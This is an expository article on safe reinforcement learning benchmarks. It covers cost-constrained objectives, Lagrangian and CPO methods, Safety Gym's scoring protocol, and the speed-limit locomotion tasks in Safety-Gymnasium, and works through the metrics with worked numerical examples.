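# Speed-limited locomotion and circling tasks as tests of safe reinforcement learning

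## Reward, cost and the cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which records broken rules. The agent's goal is then to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a limit. Researchers test such methods mostly on simulated robots, which can fall over repeatedly without hurting anyone. Many of the standard tests are simple: a robot earns reward for running or circling, and incurs cost for going too fast or leaving a marked zone.

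An agent controlling a two-legged runner reads the positions and velocities of the runner's joints at each time step and chooses a torque for each motor. Its policy, usually a small neural network that gives probabilities over actions, maps the readings to torques. A physics simulator then computes how the body moves. The running tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) use the simulator MuJoCo, while other suites use PyBullet. An episode is one attempt, from the starting pose until the runner falls or the time runs out, often after 1,000 steps. The runner earns reward for forward speed and incurs a cost of 1 on every step on which it exceeds a speed limit that the designers set for each robot, so running faster can raise both reward and cost. The total reward of an episode is its return, and the total cost is its episode cost.

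A designer could combine reward and cost into one number by subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the desired degree of safety. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the algorithm CPO, provides evidence for this. In its experiments, a four-legged robot was trained to run in a circle with fixed penalties of different sizes. The robot incurred very high costs with a penalty weight of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a weight of 5.

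### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual alternative is to leave reward alone and put a ceiling on cost. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a cost limit, d. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected episode cost. The problem is then to

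maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

With d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the runner may speed on 2.5% of its steps, on average. The objective gives no credit for reducing the cost below 25, so a policy with a return of 3,000 and a cost of 24 ranks above one with a return of 2,900 and a cost of zero. Ray and colleagues defend this feature by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured quantity makes a system no safer in any useful sense. That seems reasonable for wear on a robot's joints but less so for collisions with people. The cost limit matters only when it is binding, meaning that an agent trained on reward alone would break it. If the runner would never reach the speed limit anyway, the constrained problem and the ordinary one have the same solution.

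Much of the theory uses discounted sums, in which a reward or cost t steps into the episode is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ slightly below 1. Benchmark scores, however, are mostly plain sums. For instance, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines its constraint with discounting but reports undiscounted totals averaged over 128 test episodes.

The discounted and plain costs of an episode can differ greatly. With γ = 0.99, a runner that speeds on every step of a 1,000-step episode has a discounted cost of about 100 and a plain cost of 1,000. A runner that speeds on one step in four has a discounted cost of about 25 and a plain cost of 250, so it would satisfy a limit of 25 on the discounted cost but exceed the same limit on the plain cost tenfold. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) avoided the mismatch by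 enforcing the limit on undiscounted episode costs. When comparing algorithms, it is worth checking which sum each one constrained.

### A limit on the average

The CMDP constrains only the expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. A policy with a cost of 0 in half of its episodes and 50 in the other half meets a limit of 25. Because cost is never negative, a mean of 25 implies that at most half of all episodes have a cost of 50 or more, and at most a quarter have a cost of 100 or more. An occasional episode can still have a very high cost.

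*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, some of them stricter than a limit on average cost. Some require the total cost of every episode to stay within the limit with probability one. Others apply at every step, which is how most people would read "do not exceed the speed limit". Another caps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. Wachi and colleagues note that this probability can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a sufficiently tight limit on the expected number also limits the probability. This only helps if the limit is below 1, so a limit of 25 speeding steps does not restrict the chance of speeding at least once.

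*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) shows that an average cost within the limit can hide individual costs well above it. In one task, a small robot had to reach a goal near an unsafe region, with a cost limit of 20. An agent trained with a standard average-cost method had a mean cost of 19.21, but at least a tenth of its measured costs were 52 or higher. An agent trained on reward alone averaged 16.18, so the limit was not binding and the result is not a failure of constrained training. The overrun was milder in an arm-reaching task where the limit did bind, with a limit of 10 and a reward-only average of 18.15. There, CPO averaged 9.95, and a tenth of its costs were 11.69 or higher.

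Their own method shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains and replaces its normal reward with a penalty once the allowance is used up. On the goal task, this reduced the mean cost to 0.19 and the 99th percentile to zero, while the task score fell from 2.96 to 2.77. A more modest remedy is to keep training on the average cost but also report the tail. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compute the mean cost of the worst 10% of episodes and call a policy tail-safe only if that figure is also within the limit.

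### Lagrangian methods

Most of the algorithms in these benchmarks nevertheless target the average. The simplest family, Lagrangian methods, returns to the idea of a penalty but adjusts its weight during training. The agent maximises J_R − λJ_C, where λ is the weight. After each round of training episodes, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the weight:

new λ = max(0, old λ + α(J_C − d)),

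where α is a small step size. Cost above the limit raises the weight, and cost below the limit lowers it, though never below zero.

Suppose that d = 25, α = 0.01 and the weight starts at zero. The runner first learns to sprint, and its costs then develop as follows (the costs are invented, the arithmetic is not):

| Measured episode cost | Change in weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
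| 85 | +0.6 | 1.6 |
| 45 | +0.2 | 1.8 |
| 15 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0 | 1.7 |

In the fourth round the runner has become too cautious, so the weight falls. Speeding is then penalized a little less, and cost climbs again. A positive weight can settle only where J_C − d is zero, which means a cost of exactly 25. If the limit is not binding, the weight drops to zero and stays there, and the cost settles at whatever level results from maximizing reward alone. A well-tuned Lagrangian run on a binding limit should therefore end at the limit. A final cost far below 25 suggests that the weight has not yet come down or that the agent has failed to learn the task. Noise will put some measurements slightly above 25 and some slightly below, so whether a well-tuned run passes a strict test at the limit depends partly on luck.

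Reaching that resting point can take a while. Stooke and colleagues describe the update as integral control, in which a controller accumulates past errors, with the cost limit as the target. Such controllers tend to overshoot. The weight keeps growing while cost is above the limit, so it is too large by the time cost comes down, and cost swings below the limit before the weight recovers. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, a larger step size made the swings smaller and faster but eventually reduced the return. Stooke and colleagues got better results by adding a term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to rising cost. *SGPC* (2026) still lists cost oscillations near the limit as a common fault of Lagrangian methods, and proposes an alternative whose costs generally remain below 25 after convergence.

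### Trust-region methods and the unconstrained references

Trust-region methods limit how far each update can move the policy, because a single bad update can ruin a neural-network policy. They measure this distance by how much the policy's action probabilities change. CPO adds the cost limit to this scheme. At each update, it uses recent episodes to estimate how small changes to the policy would affect return and cost. Among the changes that stay within the permitted distance and keep predicted cost at or below d, it picks the one with the largest predicted gain in return. If no such change exists, it takes a step intended only to reduce cost. Unlike a Lagrangian method, CPO recalculates the trade-off between return and cost at each update instead of carrying a weight over from the previous one.

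Achiam and colleagues proved a loose bound on how far a CPO update can exceed the cost limit. The excess is at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where δ is the cap on the policy's movement and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy for one step. With ordinary settings of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400 times ε. Even an ε of 0.1 would allow a cost 140 above the limit, when a runner that speeds on every step has a discounted cost of only 100. The case for CPO therefore rests on experiments. In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO brought cost almost directly to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same kind of trust-region update often overshot or overcorrected.

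Two algorithms that ignore cost appear in nearly every comparison. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) is the method that CPO extends. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a simpler related method that, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), discourages large policy changes through the objective instead of imposing a hard cap. Both also have Lagrangian versions, so "PPO" and "PPO-Lagrangian" in a results table are very different agents. The plain versions serve as unconstrained references. Their return shows roughly what is achievable when safety does not count, and their cost shows whether the limit is binding, since a low cost without this reference might mean only that the task was never dangerous.

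### Seeds, learning curves and shaded bands

Many parts of training are random, including the network's initial values, the actions the agent tries and the runner's starting pose. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness for one training run, so "five seeds" means five independent runs of the same algorithm on the same task. A learning curve plots a run's performance against the number of training steps. Papers on safe reinforcement learning usually print two of these plots side by side, one for return and one for episode cost, with a horizontal line at the cost limit. For each algorithm, a solid line shows the mean over seeds, and a shaded band around it shows some measure of spread.

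The measure shown by the band in a plot varies between papers, and sometimes within one. Sootla and colleagues sometimes plot a standard deviation and sometimes the range that holds the middle 80% of results, while Tomilin and colleagues plot 95% confidence intervals. The standard deviation measures how widely individual runs scatter around their mean, and it does not systematically shrink with more seeds. The standard error measures the uncertainty of the mean itself, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the mean, or more when there are few seeds. If the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true mean.

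Suppose five runs of the runner end with costs of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35. The mean is 25, the standard deviation is 7.9, the standard error is 3.5, and the 95% confidence interval is about 15 to 35. Twenty runs with the same mean and standard deviation would narrow the interval to about 21 to 29. The width of the band on a plot of the same data therefore depends on which of these measures it shows. With only a few seeds, even a sizeable gap between two algorithms may be noise.

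These bands reveal little about individual episodes. Each run's cost is already an average over many episodes before anyone compares seeds, so five runs can all have mean costs close to 20 even if one in ten episodes in each run has a cost of 52.

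## OpenAI's Safety Gym: navigation hazards and a protocol for scoring safety

Until 2019, researchers mostly tested constrained agents on tasks of their own choosing and had no agreed way to compare the results. Some judged learning curves by eye and preferred algorithms whose costs had fewer or smaller spikes. Others counted how often an agent entered a forbidden state during training. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym at OpenAI to standardize both the tasks and the scoring. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience any.

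Safety Gym's tasks test navigation rather than speed. A robot moves through a cluttered area and incurs a cost when it touches certain objects or enters certain zones. The code also contains tasks that reward running in a straight line or in a circle, but Ray and colleagues meant these for debugging and left them out of the benchmark. Later suites of running and circling tasks nevertheless reuse Safety Gym's 0-or-1 costs, and often its cost limit of 25.

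### Robots, tasks and hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides over a flat surface, with one motor for turning and another for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels and a free-rolling third, so it must coordinate both motors even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and an agent must learn to walk with it before learning anything else. Each robot can attempt three tasks. In Goal it moves to a marked circle, in Button it presses the highlighted button among several, and in Push it pushes a box into a marked circle. A new target appears after each success, and the episode continues until step 1,000.

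Each of the nine combinations of robot and task comes in three levels of difficulty. The nine level 0 environments contain nothing unsafe and are for debugging. The 18 environments at levels 1 and 2 are constrained and make up the benchmark, with level 2 much more crowded. The simulator shuffles the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route and has to rely on simulated distance sensors, which report the direction and closeness of each kind of object.

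Five kinds of object can incur cost:

| Object | Description | When it incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Circle on the ground, with no physical body | The robot is inside it |
| Vase | Small, movable block | The robot touches or moves it |
| Pillar | Rigid, fixed obstacle | The robot touches it |
| Button | Any button other than the highlighted one | The robot presses it |
| Gremlin | Object that travels in a small circle | The robot touches it |

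Some objects in a scene incur no cost when the robot hits them. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation page, level 1 of the Goal task has eight hazards and one vase that the robot can hit without cost, while level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases, all of which incur cost. For level 1 of Button, Safety-Gymnasium lists four gremlins, four hazards and the wrong buttons. Level 1 of Push has two hazards and one pillar that incurs no cost.

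The simulator reports a separate cost for each kind of object and a total. In the benchmark, the total is 1 if any of the separate costs is positive and 0 otherwise. A robot that stands in a hazard while shoving a vase incurs the same cost as one barely inside the hazard. The episode cost is the number of unsafe steps, from 0 to 1,000. Ray and colleagues apply a single limit to this number, although the separate costs would allow one limit for collisions and another for entering hazards.

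### One Goal episode in numbers

The reward in the Goal task consists of progress plus a bonus. If D_t is the distance from the robot to the centre of the goal at step t, the reward is

r_t = β(D_{t−1} − D_t) + R if the robot has just reached the goal, and β(D_{t−1} − D_t) otherwise.

OpenAI's code builds the environments in *engine.py*, where the defaults are β = 1, R = 1 and a goal radius of 0.3. Moving away from the goal gives a negative reward.

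For example, a robot that starts 1.8 units from the centre of the goal and approaches in a straight line at 0.015 units per step reaches the edge of the goal circle after 100 steps. It earns 1.5 for progress and a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal, for a total of 2.5. If its path crosses a hazard for five steps, it also incurs a cost of 5. Driving around the hazard would also earn 2.5, because the progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, whatever the route. However, the detour takes more time, so a robot that avoids hazards this way reaches fewer goals before the episode ends.

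Now let every new goal appear 1.8 units away with a hazard in between, and let each detour add 25 steps. Three policies then compare as follows (the figures are invented, but the reward rule is the real one):

| Policy | Goals reached in 1,000 steps | Return | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross every hazard | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Cross five hazards, drive around four | 9 | 22.5 | 25 |
| Drive around every hazard | 8 | 20 | 0 |

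With a cost limit of 25, the middle policy is the best of the three because it reaches one more goal than the fully cautious policy while using exactly its allowance of unsafe steps. The first row is close to what happens in practice. In the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, PPO trained on reward alone reached a return of 25.2 and a cost of 53.1, according to a copy of Safety Gym's reference scores in the code repository *CAL* (zifanwu, 2024). PPO's cost exceeded 25 in all 18 environments, ranging from 30 in Push level 1 to 312 in Button level 2, both with the Doggo robot, so the limit is binding in every environment.

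### Three metrics and a ranking rule

Ray and colleagues describe each training run by three numbers. Two of them, the average return and the average episode cost, measure the policy at the end of training. The third, the cost rate, is the sum of all costs during training divided by the total number of steps. When each step costs 0 or 1, this is the fraction of training steps that were unsafe. The limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a rate of 0.025, so a run with a rate of 0.025 or less met the limit on average across its training episodes. Such a run can still include up to 250,000 unsafe steps out of 10 million.

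They prefer a rate to a total because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also count all costs, not only the excess over the limit, reasoning that equal sums of cost usually carry equal risk. Both choices have drawbacks, some of which they acknowledge. A run whose cost varies widely can have the same rate as a steady one, although the steady one is clearly preferable. A dangerous start also affects the rate less the longer the run continues. If 10% of the first million steps are unsafe and 2% of all later ones are, stopping after 2 million steps gives a cost rate of 0.06 and 120,000 unsafe steps. Continuing to 10 million lowers the rate to 0.028 but raises the number of unsafe steps to 280,000.

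The ranking rule places any agent that breaks the cost limit at the end of training below every agent that meets it, whatever their returns. If two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one ranks higher if it does better on return or cost rate and at least as well on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither ranks higher. The rule does not rank agents that break the limit against one another, even if one has a cost of 26 and the other a cost of 260.

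The cost rate fits poorly with the argument that safety saturates. If two agents have equal returns, the one with fewer unsafe steps during training ranks higher, even if both stayed within the limit throughout.

To average over environments, Ray and colleagues divide each metric by the corresponding PPO result:

- normalised return = J_R / J_R(PPO)
- normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / (J_C(PPO) − d)
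- normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

Here ρ is the cost rate, and a tiny minimum value in the second denominator prevents division by zero. PPO thus scores 1 on all three. An agent in the Point Goal task with a return of 15, a cost of 30 and a cost rate of 0.03 has a normalised return of 0.60, a normalised violation of 5/28.1 = 0.18 and, since PPO's cost rate in that task was 0.063, a normalised cost rate of 0.48. The violation score is easy to confuse with the normalised cost in other benchmarks, which is episode cost divided by the limit. The same agent would have a normalised cost of 30/25 = 1.2, and the boundary between safe and unsafe on that measure is 1 instead of 0.

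Dividing by PPO's excess cost also gives the environments very unequal weights. Exceeding the limit by five unsafe steps counts as 0.18 in Point Goal, 0.02 with Doggo in Button level 2, and 1.01 with Doggo in Push level 1, where PPO itself exceeds the limit by only five. Costs below the limit cannot offset costs above it. If two runs in Point Goal end at costs of 20 and 30, their average cost is 25, which meets the limit, but their average violation is 0.09. A well-tuned Lagrangian method, whose cost fluctuates around the limit, will therefore tend to score slightly above zero. Ray and colleagues allow for this by requiring only that the average violation be within noise of zero.

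### Lagrangian methods against CPO

The 2019 experiment compared PPO and TRPO, their Lagrangian versions, and CPO, all with a cost limit of 25. Point and Car agents trained for 10 million steps and Doggo agents for 100 million, with three seeds per environment. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each class of algorithm and caution that the results may not show any of them at its best. Averaged over all 18 environments and rounded to two decimals, the normalised results were:

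| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

Both Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, but their returns were at most a third of PPO's. CPO kept most of PPO's return, but its excess cost was still 59% of PPO's. The ranking rule therefore places CPO below both Lagrangian methods. It doesn't rank either Lagrangian method above the other, because one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate. OpenAI announced that Lagrangian methods were "surprisingly better than CPO", which reversed the result in the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both that paper and the Safety Gym paper.

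The averages hide large differences between robots. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return and had a violation of 0.014, while CPO matched PPO's return with about a third of PPO's excess cost. With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian had normalised returns of 0.0 and 0.054, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk to its targets. These two agents met the limit but achieved almost nothing, and the ranking rule still puts them above CPO, which earned 55% of PPO's return with slightly more than PPO's excess cost. The rule makes sense if the limit is a hard requirement, but for Doggo it gives little indication of which algorithm is closest to solving the task safely.

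Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's overshoot to approximation errors and infer that the Safety Gym environments are harder than those in the 2017 experiments. Their version of CPO also lacked the original's learned predictor of failures, which adjusted the cost signal.

Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, points to a different cause: the random noise an agent adds to its actions during training in order to discover better ones. This noise will sometimes push a robot into a hazard it has learned to pass just outside, and if the noise stays equally strong throughout training, it keeps adding cost to the end. Gronauer reduced the noise steadily towards zero during training and switched it off for the final test. CPO's average cost then met the limit on 13 of 16 tasks, including three of the four that resemble Safety Gym's Goal task, even without the failure predictor.

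This is good evidence that CPO's overshoot is not inherent in the algorithm, but it does not isolate the noise as the cause. Gronauer also used a different simulator and searched for the best settings on each task separately, whereas the 2019 experiment used hand-tuned settings for each class of algorithm. The two experiments also can't be compared on cost rate, because *Bullet-Safety-Gym* doesn't count violations during training and scores only the final policy. Lagrangian methods still had an advantage, though in a different form, with TRPO-Lagrangian outperforming the other constrained algorithms, including CPO, on 10 of the 16 tasks. CPO's high returns in Safety Gym may therefore have depended on its unsafe steps.

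### Long violations and brief ones

All of these scores add up unsafe steps without regard to their order. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that one long violation can be more harmful than several brief ones with the same total. In their example, two paths near a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but one stays in the zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They argue that the agent on the second path also learns more, because it explores the zone's boundary, where the best safe policy lies.

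Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. For each episode, it takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divides it by the length of the episode. Two episodes of 50 steps with 12 unsafe steps each show the difference:

| Pattern of unsafe steps | Episode cost | Fraction of steps unsafe | Longest run / episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 12 | 12 | 0.24 | 12/50 = 0.24 |
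| Four separate runs of 3 | 12 | 0.24 | 3/50 = 0.06 |

Each batch of episodes collected between two policy updates receives the score of its highest-scoring episode, so a batch with both of these episodes scores 0.24. EMCC is the average of the batch scores, calculated separately for each third of training. To focus on the most dangerous behaviour, Eckel and colleagues can also average only the highest-scoring batches, such as the top 10%.

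They trained five constrained algorithms with three seeds each on Circle2D, a small circle-shaped task of their own, and on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. In the hardest version of Circle2D, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that constrains the costliest episodes instead of the average, had the same cost rate of 0.11, but in the last third of training CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and WCSAC had 0.50. In a circling task with the Point robot, the two measures gave opposite safety rankings for TRPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian had about half the cost rate (0.17 against 0.33) but a higher EMCC in the middle third of training (0.77 against 0.26). SAC-Lagrangian had more unsafe steps overall, but they came in shorter stretches.

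Some of that gap may come from how the metric works. TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch in this task and SAC-Lagrangian only one. The maximum of 20 episodes will usually be higher than the value of a single episode, even if both algorithms behave identically. The comparison between CPO and WCSAC has the same problem, but there the bias is against CPO, which still had the lower EMCC.

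In a speed-limit task with Hopper, a one-legged runner, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs early in training than SAC-LB, a method that replaces the Lagrangian weight with a smooth barrier near the limit. But TRPO-Lagrangian's episodes were also much shorter, because an episode ends early if the runner fails, and a short episode leaves less time for speeding. TRPO-Lagrangian scores as more dangerous on EMCC, which divides by episode length, at 0.85 against 0.76. Dividing by length can also overstate the danger of short episodes. A runner that speeds for 17 steps and falls at step 20 scores 0.85, more than one that speeds for 700 consecutive steps in a full episode of 1,000.

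A policy that ignores the rule can also have a low EMCC. In three of the four versions of Circle2D, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden zone, with a final cost of about 9 against a limit of 5. Crossing by the shortest route takes few steps, and nine consecutive steps out of 50 give an EMCC of only 0.18. TRPO-Lagrangian therefore had the lowest EMCC of all five algorithms late in training. Eckel and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve, where a steady cost above the limit reveals such a policy.

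Whether long violations are worse than brief ones depends on what the cost stands for. Prolonged speeding might overheat a motor that could tolerate short bursts. With Safety Gym's vases, repeated brief collisions seem worse than one long push, since ten collisions could break ten vases and the push would break only one. The long push would nevertheless get the worse EMCC score.

Later work does not appear to have adopted the metric. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control* (SRMPC), a driving study from December 2025, still reports episode cost and cost rate, though its episodes end at the first collision or road exit, so no violation can last longer than one step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further than Safety Gym by requiring every policy the agent runs during training to meet the cost limit, but it still limits the expected sum of costs. *CRAX* has its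 own training-time measure.

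## Speed limits for running robots: the MuJoCo velocity tasks

In the velocity tasks, a robot moves under a speed limit through a world without obstacles. The tasks use six robots that researchers had long trained in MuJoCo without any constraint. Hopper has one leg and three motors. Walker2d and HalfCheetah each have two legs and six motors, and like Hopper they can travel only along a straight line. Ant has four legs and eight motors, Humanoid has 17 motors, and Swimmer is a chain of three links with two motors that wriggles through a fluid. Ant, Humanoid and Swimmer can travel in any horizontal direction.

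### Speed itself as the cost

The tasks go back to Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, who made the cost of each step equal to the robot's speed:

- c = √(v_x² + v_y²) for a robot that moves on a plane
- c = |v_x| for a robot that moves along a line

Here v_x is the forward velocity and v_y the sideways velocity. All movement added to the cost, and the cost limit capped the total, so no particular speed made a step unsafe. Zhang and colleagues set each robot's limit at half the cost PPO reached after training on reward alone for a million steps. The limit was 151.99 for HalfCheetah and 20.14 for Humanoid.

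These limits apply to a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, the weights in a 1,000-step episode add up to about 100, so a limit of 152 allows a weighted average speed of about 1.5 metres per second. The results only make sense if the cost is discounted. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, FOCOPS, ended with a HalfCheetah cost of 152 and a return of 1,612. When a robot moves along a line, its total reward for forward speed cannot exceed the sum of its speeds, so the undiscounted sum must have been at least 1,612, far above the reported 152.

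Because of discounting, speed early in an episode adds far more to the cost than speed late in it. The first 100 steps account for 63% of the weight, and running at 6 metres per second throughout the second half of the episode would add only about 4 to the cost. The limit would therefore do little to prevent a late sprint, although a policy that does not observe the time cannot easily plan one.

FOCOPS updates the policy in two stages. It first works out the ideal new policy without worrying about whether a neural network can represent it:

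π\*(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp[(A(s,a) − νA_C(s,a)) / λ]

A(s,a) is the advantage of action a in state s, meaning how much more return it brings than the current policy's average action there. A_C is the same quantity for cost. The weight ν adjusts as in a Lagrangian method, and λ controls how far the policy moves. Suppose pushing harder has a reward advantage of 1.5 and a cost advantage of 1. With λ = 1.5, the update multiplies its probability by 2.7 before rescaling if ν = 0, and by 0.72 if ν = 2. In the second stage, FOCOPS trains the network to imitate this ideal policy. The more recent algorithm paper *CSPO* (2026) still presents FOCOPS in this form.

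Zhang and colleagues compared FOCOPS with CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, using ten seeds per robot. FOCOPS had the highest return on five of the six robots. On HalfCheetah, TRPO-Lagrangian had a slightly higher return (1,622 against 1,612), but its cost of 165 was nearly 9% above the limit.

They then tested the trained agents on new random seeds. For each algorithm and robot, they picked the run with the highest return among those that met the limit at the end of training. On ten new seeds, FOCOPS again had the highest return on five robots, but its average cost exceeded the limit on three: Ant (105.2 against 103.1), HalfCheetah (158.4 against 152.0) and Humanoid (21.6 against 20.1). The limit fell clearly outside the 95% confidence interval only for Humanoid. Some overshoot is expected, because a run chosen for a high return and a cost just within the limit probably did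 well partly by luck.

### A cost of 1 above the speed limit

Safety-Gymnasium kept the six robots but switched to a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. Its *Safe Velocity* documentation page defines the speed as √(v_x² + v_y²) for Ant and Humanoid, and as |v_x| for the three robots that travel along a line. Swimmer also moves on a plane, but only its velocity along the x-axis counts, because the wriggling that propels it also creates sideways velocity.

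For Ant and Humanoid, the reward depends only on forward velocity, while the cost depends on speed in any horizontal direction. An Ant that runs at exactly the speed limit but 30 degrees off course receives a 13% smaller reward for velocity than one that runs straight at the same speed.

The old and new costs can rank the same behaviours differently. Consider five steps by HalfCheetah, whose speed limit is 3.2096 metres per second (the speeds are invented):

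| Behaviour | Speeds | Cost if speed is the cost | Cost if only speeding counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One burst | 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Steady, just below the limit | 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 | 16 | 0 |
| Steady, just above the limit | 3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 16.5 | 5 |
| Flat out | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 30 | 5 |

With speed as the cost, the burst is the safest behaviour, and the two steady runs are almost as safe as each other. With the binary cost, the steady run below the limit is the safest, and running just above the limit is as bad as running at full speed. The binary cost is closer to a road speed limit, except that the penalty does not increase with speed above the limit.

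If speed is the cost, reward and cost are nearly the same quantity for a robot moving along a line. The agent can accumulate only a fixed total of speed, and apart from discounting and motor effort, it makes no difference when it does so. The binary cost makes the problem more interesting because the agent has to run as fast as possible without exceeding the limit. However, it gives less guidance to an agent that is already far above the limit. Slowing from 6 to 5 metres per second reduces the speed-based cost by a sixth but leaves the binary cost unchanged. In practice this may matter little, because an untrained robot barely moves and so approaches the limit from below.

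The two definitions are easy to confuse, partly because Ji and colleagues give both in the paper that introduced Safety-Gymnasium. Its main text describes the cost as the norm of the robot's velocity, and an appendix defines it as 1 above the limit and 0 otherwise. Their results show that they used the binary version, because one of their HalfCheetah agents had a return of 3,025 and a cost of exactly zero, which would be impossible if the cost were speed itself. In other papers too, a runner with a high forward speed and a cost near zero must have trained on the binary version.

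The choice of cost definition also changes what a limit on average cost restricts. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) develops methods that constrain the long-run average cost per step instead of a discounted sum. For these robots, such a limit would cap the average speed under the 2020 definition and the share of time spent speeding under the newer one.

### Half the speed of a trained agent

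Safety-Gymnasium's designers set each speed limit at half of the maximum speed that PPO reached after training on reward alone. The rule resembles the one from 2020, but it halves a speed instead of a discounted sum of speeds. The limits have changed between versions of the tasks:

| Robot | Version 0 (m/s) | Version 1, current (m/s) | Current limit / old limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.37315 | 0.7402 | 1.98 |
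| Ant | 2.5745 | 2.6222 | 1.02 |
| Humanoid | 2.3475 | 1.4149 | 0.60 |
| Walker2d | 1.7075 | 2.3415 | 1.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.8795 | 3.2096 | 1.11 |
| Swimmer | 0.04845 | 0.2282 | 4.71 |

Ant's speed limit hardly changed from version 0 to version 1, but Swimmer's rose almost fivefold and Humanoid's fell by 40%. A Humanoid moving steadily at 2 metres per second would have a cost of zero in version 0 and 1,000 in version 1. Results from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the task names differ only in version number.

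It is also unclear how long the reference agent trained. One version of Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* documentation page gives 1 million steps, and another gives 10 million. The difference matters because PPO usually keeps getting faster over this range. The reference agent's top speed on HalfCheetah, inferred by doubling the current limit, was 6.4 metres per second. The PPO agent that Ji and colleagues later used for comparison had a return of 7,014, so it must have averaged at least 7.0 metres per second, more than twice the limit.

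This makes the limits somewhat arbitrary, because they depend on how fast each robot ran after a certain amount of training with one algorithm rather than on any speed at which it would become dangerous. A better algorithm would probably have produced higher limits for every robot. This hardly matters for comparing algorithms, provided that everyone uses the same limits, but it matters more if someone wants to interpret an agent's cost as a measure of danger.

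### The highest lawful return

Ji and colleagues used the common cost limit of 25 speeding steps per episode. The time this allows depends on the robot, because the length of a simulation step varies between robots. HalfCheetah's steps last 0.05 seconds, so it may speed for 1.25 seconds of a 50-second episode. Hopper's steps last 0.008 seconds, so it may speed for only 0.2 seconds of an 8-second episode.

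Because the task is so simple, it is possible to calculate roughly how well a perfect agent could do. HalfCheetah's reward at each step is

r = v_x − 0.1‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖² is the sum of its six squared motor commands, each between −1 and 1. Running at exactly the speed limit for 1,000 steps earns 3,210 before control costs. The 25 permitted fast steps add little. Even if the robot could jump to twice the speed limit for those steps and back again, it would gain only 25 × 3.21 = 80. If the average squared command is 0.25, control costs take away 0.1 × 6 × 0.25 × 1,000 = 150. The best lawful return is therefore somewhere around 3,100, with a little less for a slow start.

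An agent that obeys the limit can thus earn only about 45% of the 7,014 return that PPO earned without a constraint. Normalised reward divides an agent's return by PPO's, so it can make such an agent look mediocre even though it is running about as well as the limit allows.

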